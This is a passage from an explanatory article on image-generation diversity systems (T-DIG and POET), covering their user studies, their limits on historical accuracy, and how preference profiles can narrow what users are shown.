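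The people who used T-DIG mostly liked it, and 89% found asking for variations more useful than accepting the ordinary pictures. About half noted that the strength control was poorly calibrated, and the system had trouble varying camera angles. T-DIG adds little delay, since writing four prompts takes about half a second, while drawing four pictures usually takes 5 to 11 seconds. The trained prompt writers also increased variety on OpenAI's GPT Image 2, although OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-Image-2.6, in November 2026, according to its *Changelog*.

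T-DIG doesn't check whether a request calls for a range of answers. The researchers removed prompts about named real people from the training data and kept only those with at least three things that could sensibly vary. The reward doesn't check historical facts either. If a user asks only for more variety "overall" in pictures of "a German soldier from 1943", the system could repeat Gemini's mistake. A system that first classified the request, as Jain and colleagues' system does for text, could limit the variation to details such as pose, setting and weather.

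Controls also leave the first set of pictures unchanged, so anyone who accepts that set gets the image model's defaults. T-DIG therefore helps people who want variety more than it corrects an overall imbalance across users' pictures.

### Remembering what a user liked

A system that remembers earlier choices can save users from explaining themselves again. *POET* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines this kind of memory with automatic variety. It looks for features that a model's pictures have in common, then writes new prompts that vary them. For "an ancient artist", it found that the pictures kept showing a bearded old man and proposed alternatives such as a young Egyptian woman. It also keeps a profile of each user's prompts, satisfaction ratings, and favourite and least favourite pictures.

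A study of 28 people recruited through American college campuses compared POET, which varies its pictures automatically, with an ordinary image model. Participants designed things such as a coffee machine advertisement and a superhero. When neither system used a profile, POET's pictures scored 0.6 points higher for satisfaction on a seven-point scale. When both did, POET's advantage was 0.65 points, and its users needed 1.35 fewer rounds on average. Automatic variety therefore helped with or without a profile. The study didn't measure how much the profile itself helped, because it only compared the systems when both had one or neither did.

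One objection to such profiles is that they show each user only what is already familiar. Suppose a user shown both male and female superheroes would choose a man six times out of ten. A system that always draws the kind they have chosen most often will soon draw only men. Because no women appear, the user can't correct the profile by choosing one, and a slight preference becomes a permanent default.

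The company's overall figures might not show this problem, just as they can fail to show repetition within a single prompt. The total could look balanced even if each user saw only men or only women. People's estimates of a profession shift with the pictures they see, so each user could still get a misleading impression.

Some people want the familiar option, and they may have good reasons. One participant in Han and colleagues' study said she would probably choose a more masculine superhero to appeal to a wide range of players. In the apartment task, several preferred the minimalist style common in the West. But others asked for characters unlike the usual ones, and one was delighted by a design he hadn't expected. Many began with no clear preference and developed one as they looked at the pictures. A profile that narrowed the choices early would leave less room for preferences to develop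 this way. The experiment can't show how serious the narrowing would become, because its sessions lasted about an hour and POET kept adding variety throughout.

The objection applies more to some things a system might remember than to others. If a user follows the San Francisco Giants, that helps identify which team they mean by "the Giants", and there is no reason to show them the New York roster for variety. But if a user has liked three pictures of male doctors, "a doctor" still doesn't mean a man, because they may have liked the pictures for another reason, such as the lighting. POET's profile can record the age and ethnicity of the people in a user's favourite pictures, so POET could treat an incidental feature as a preference.

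For open details like these, a system could use the profile for three of four pictures and ignore it for the fourth. It could also show the user what it has inferred, as APE does with its editable list of requirements, so someone who finds "male" listed under "doctor" can delete it.
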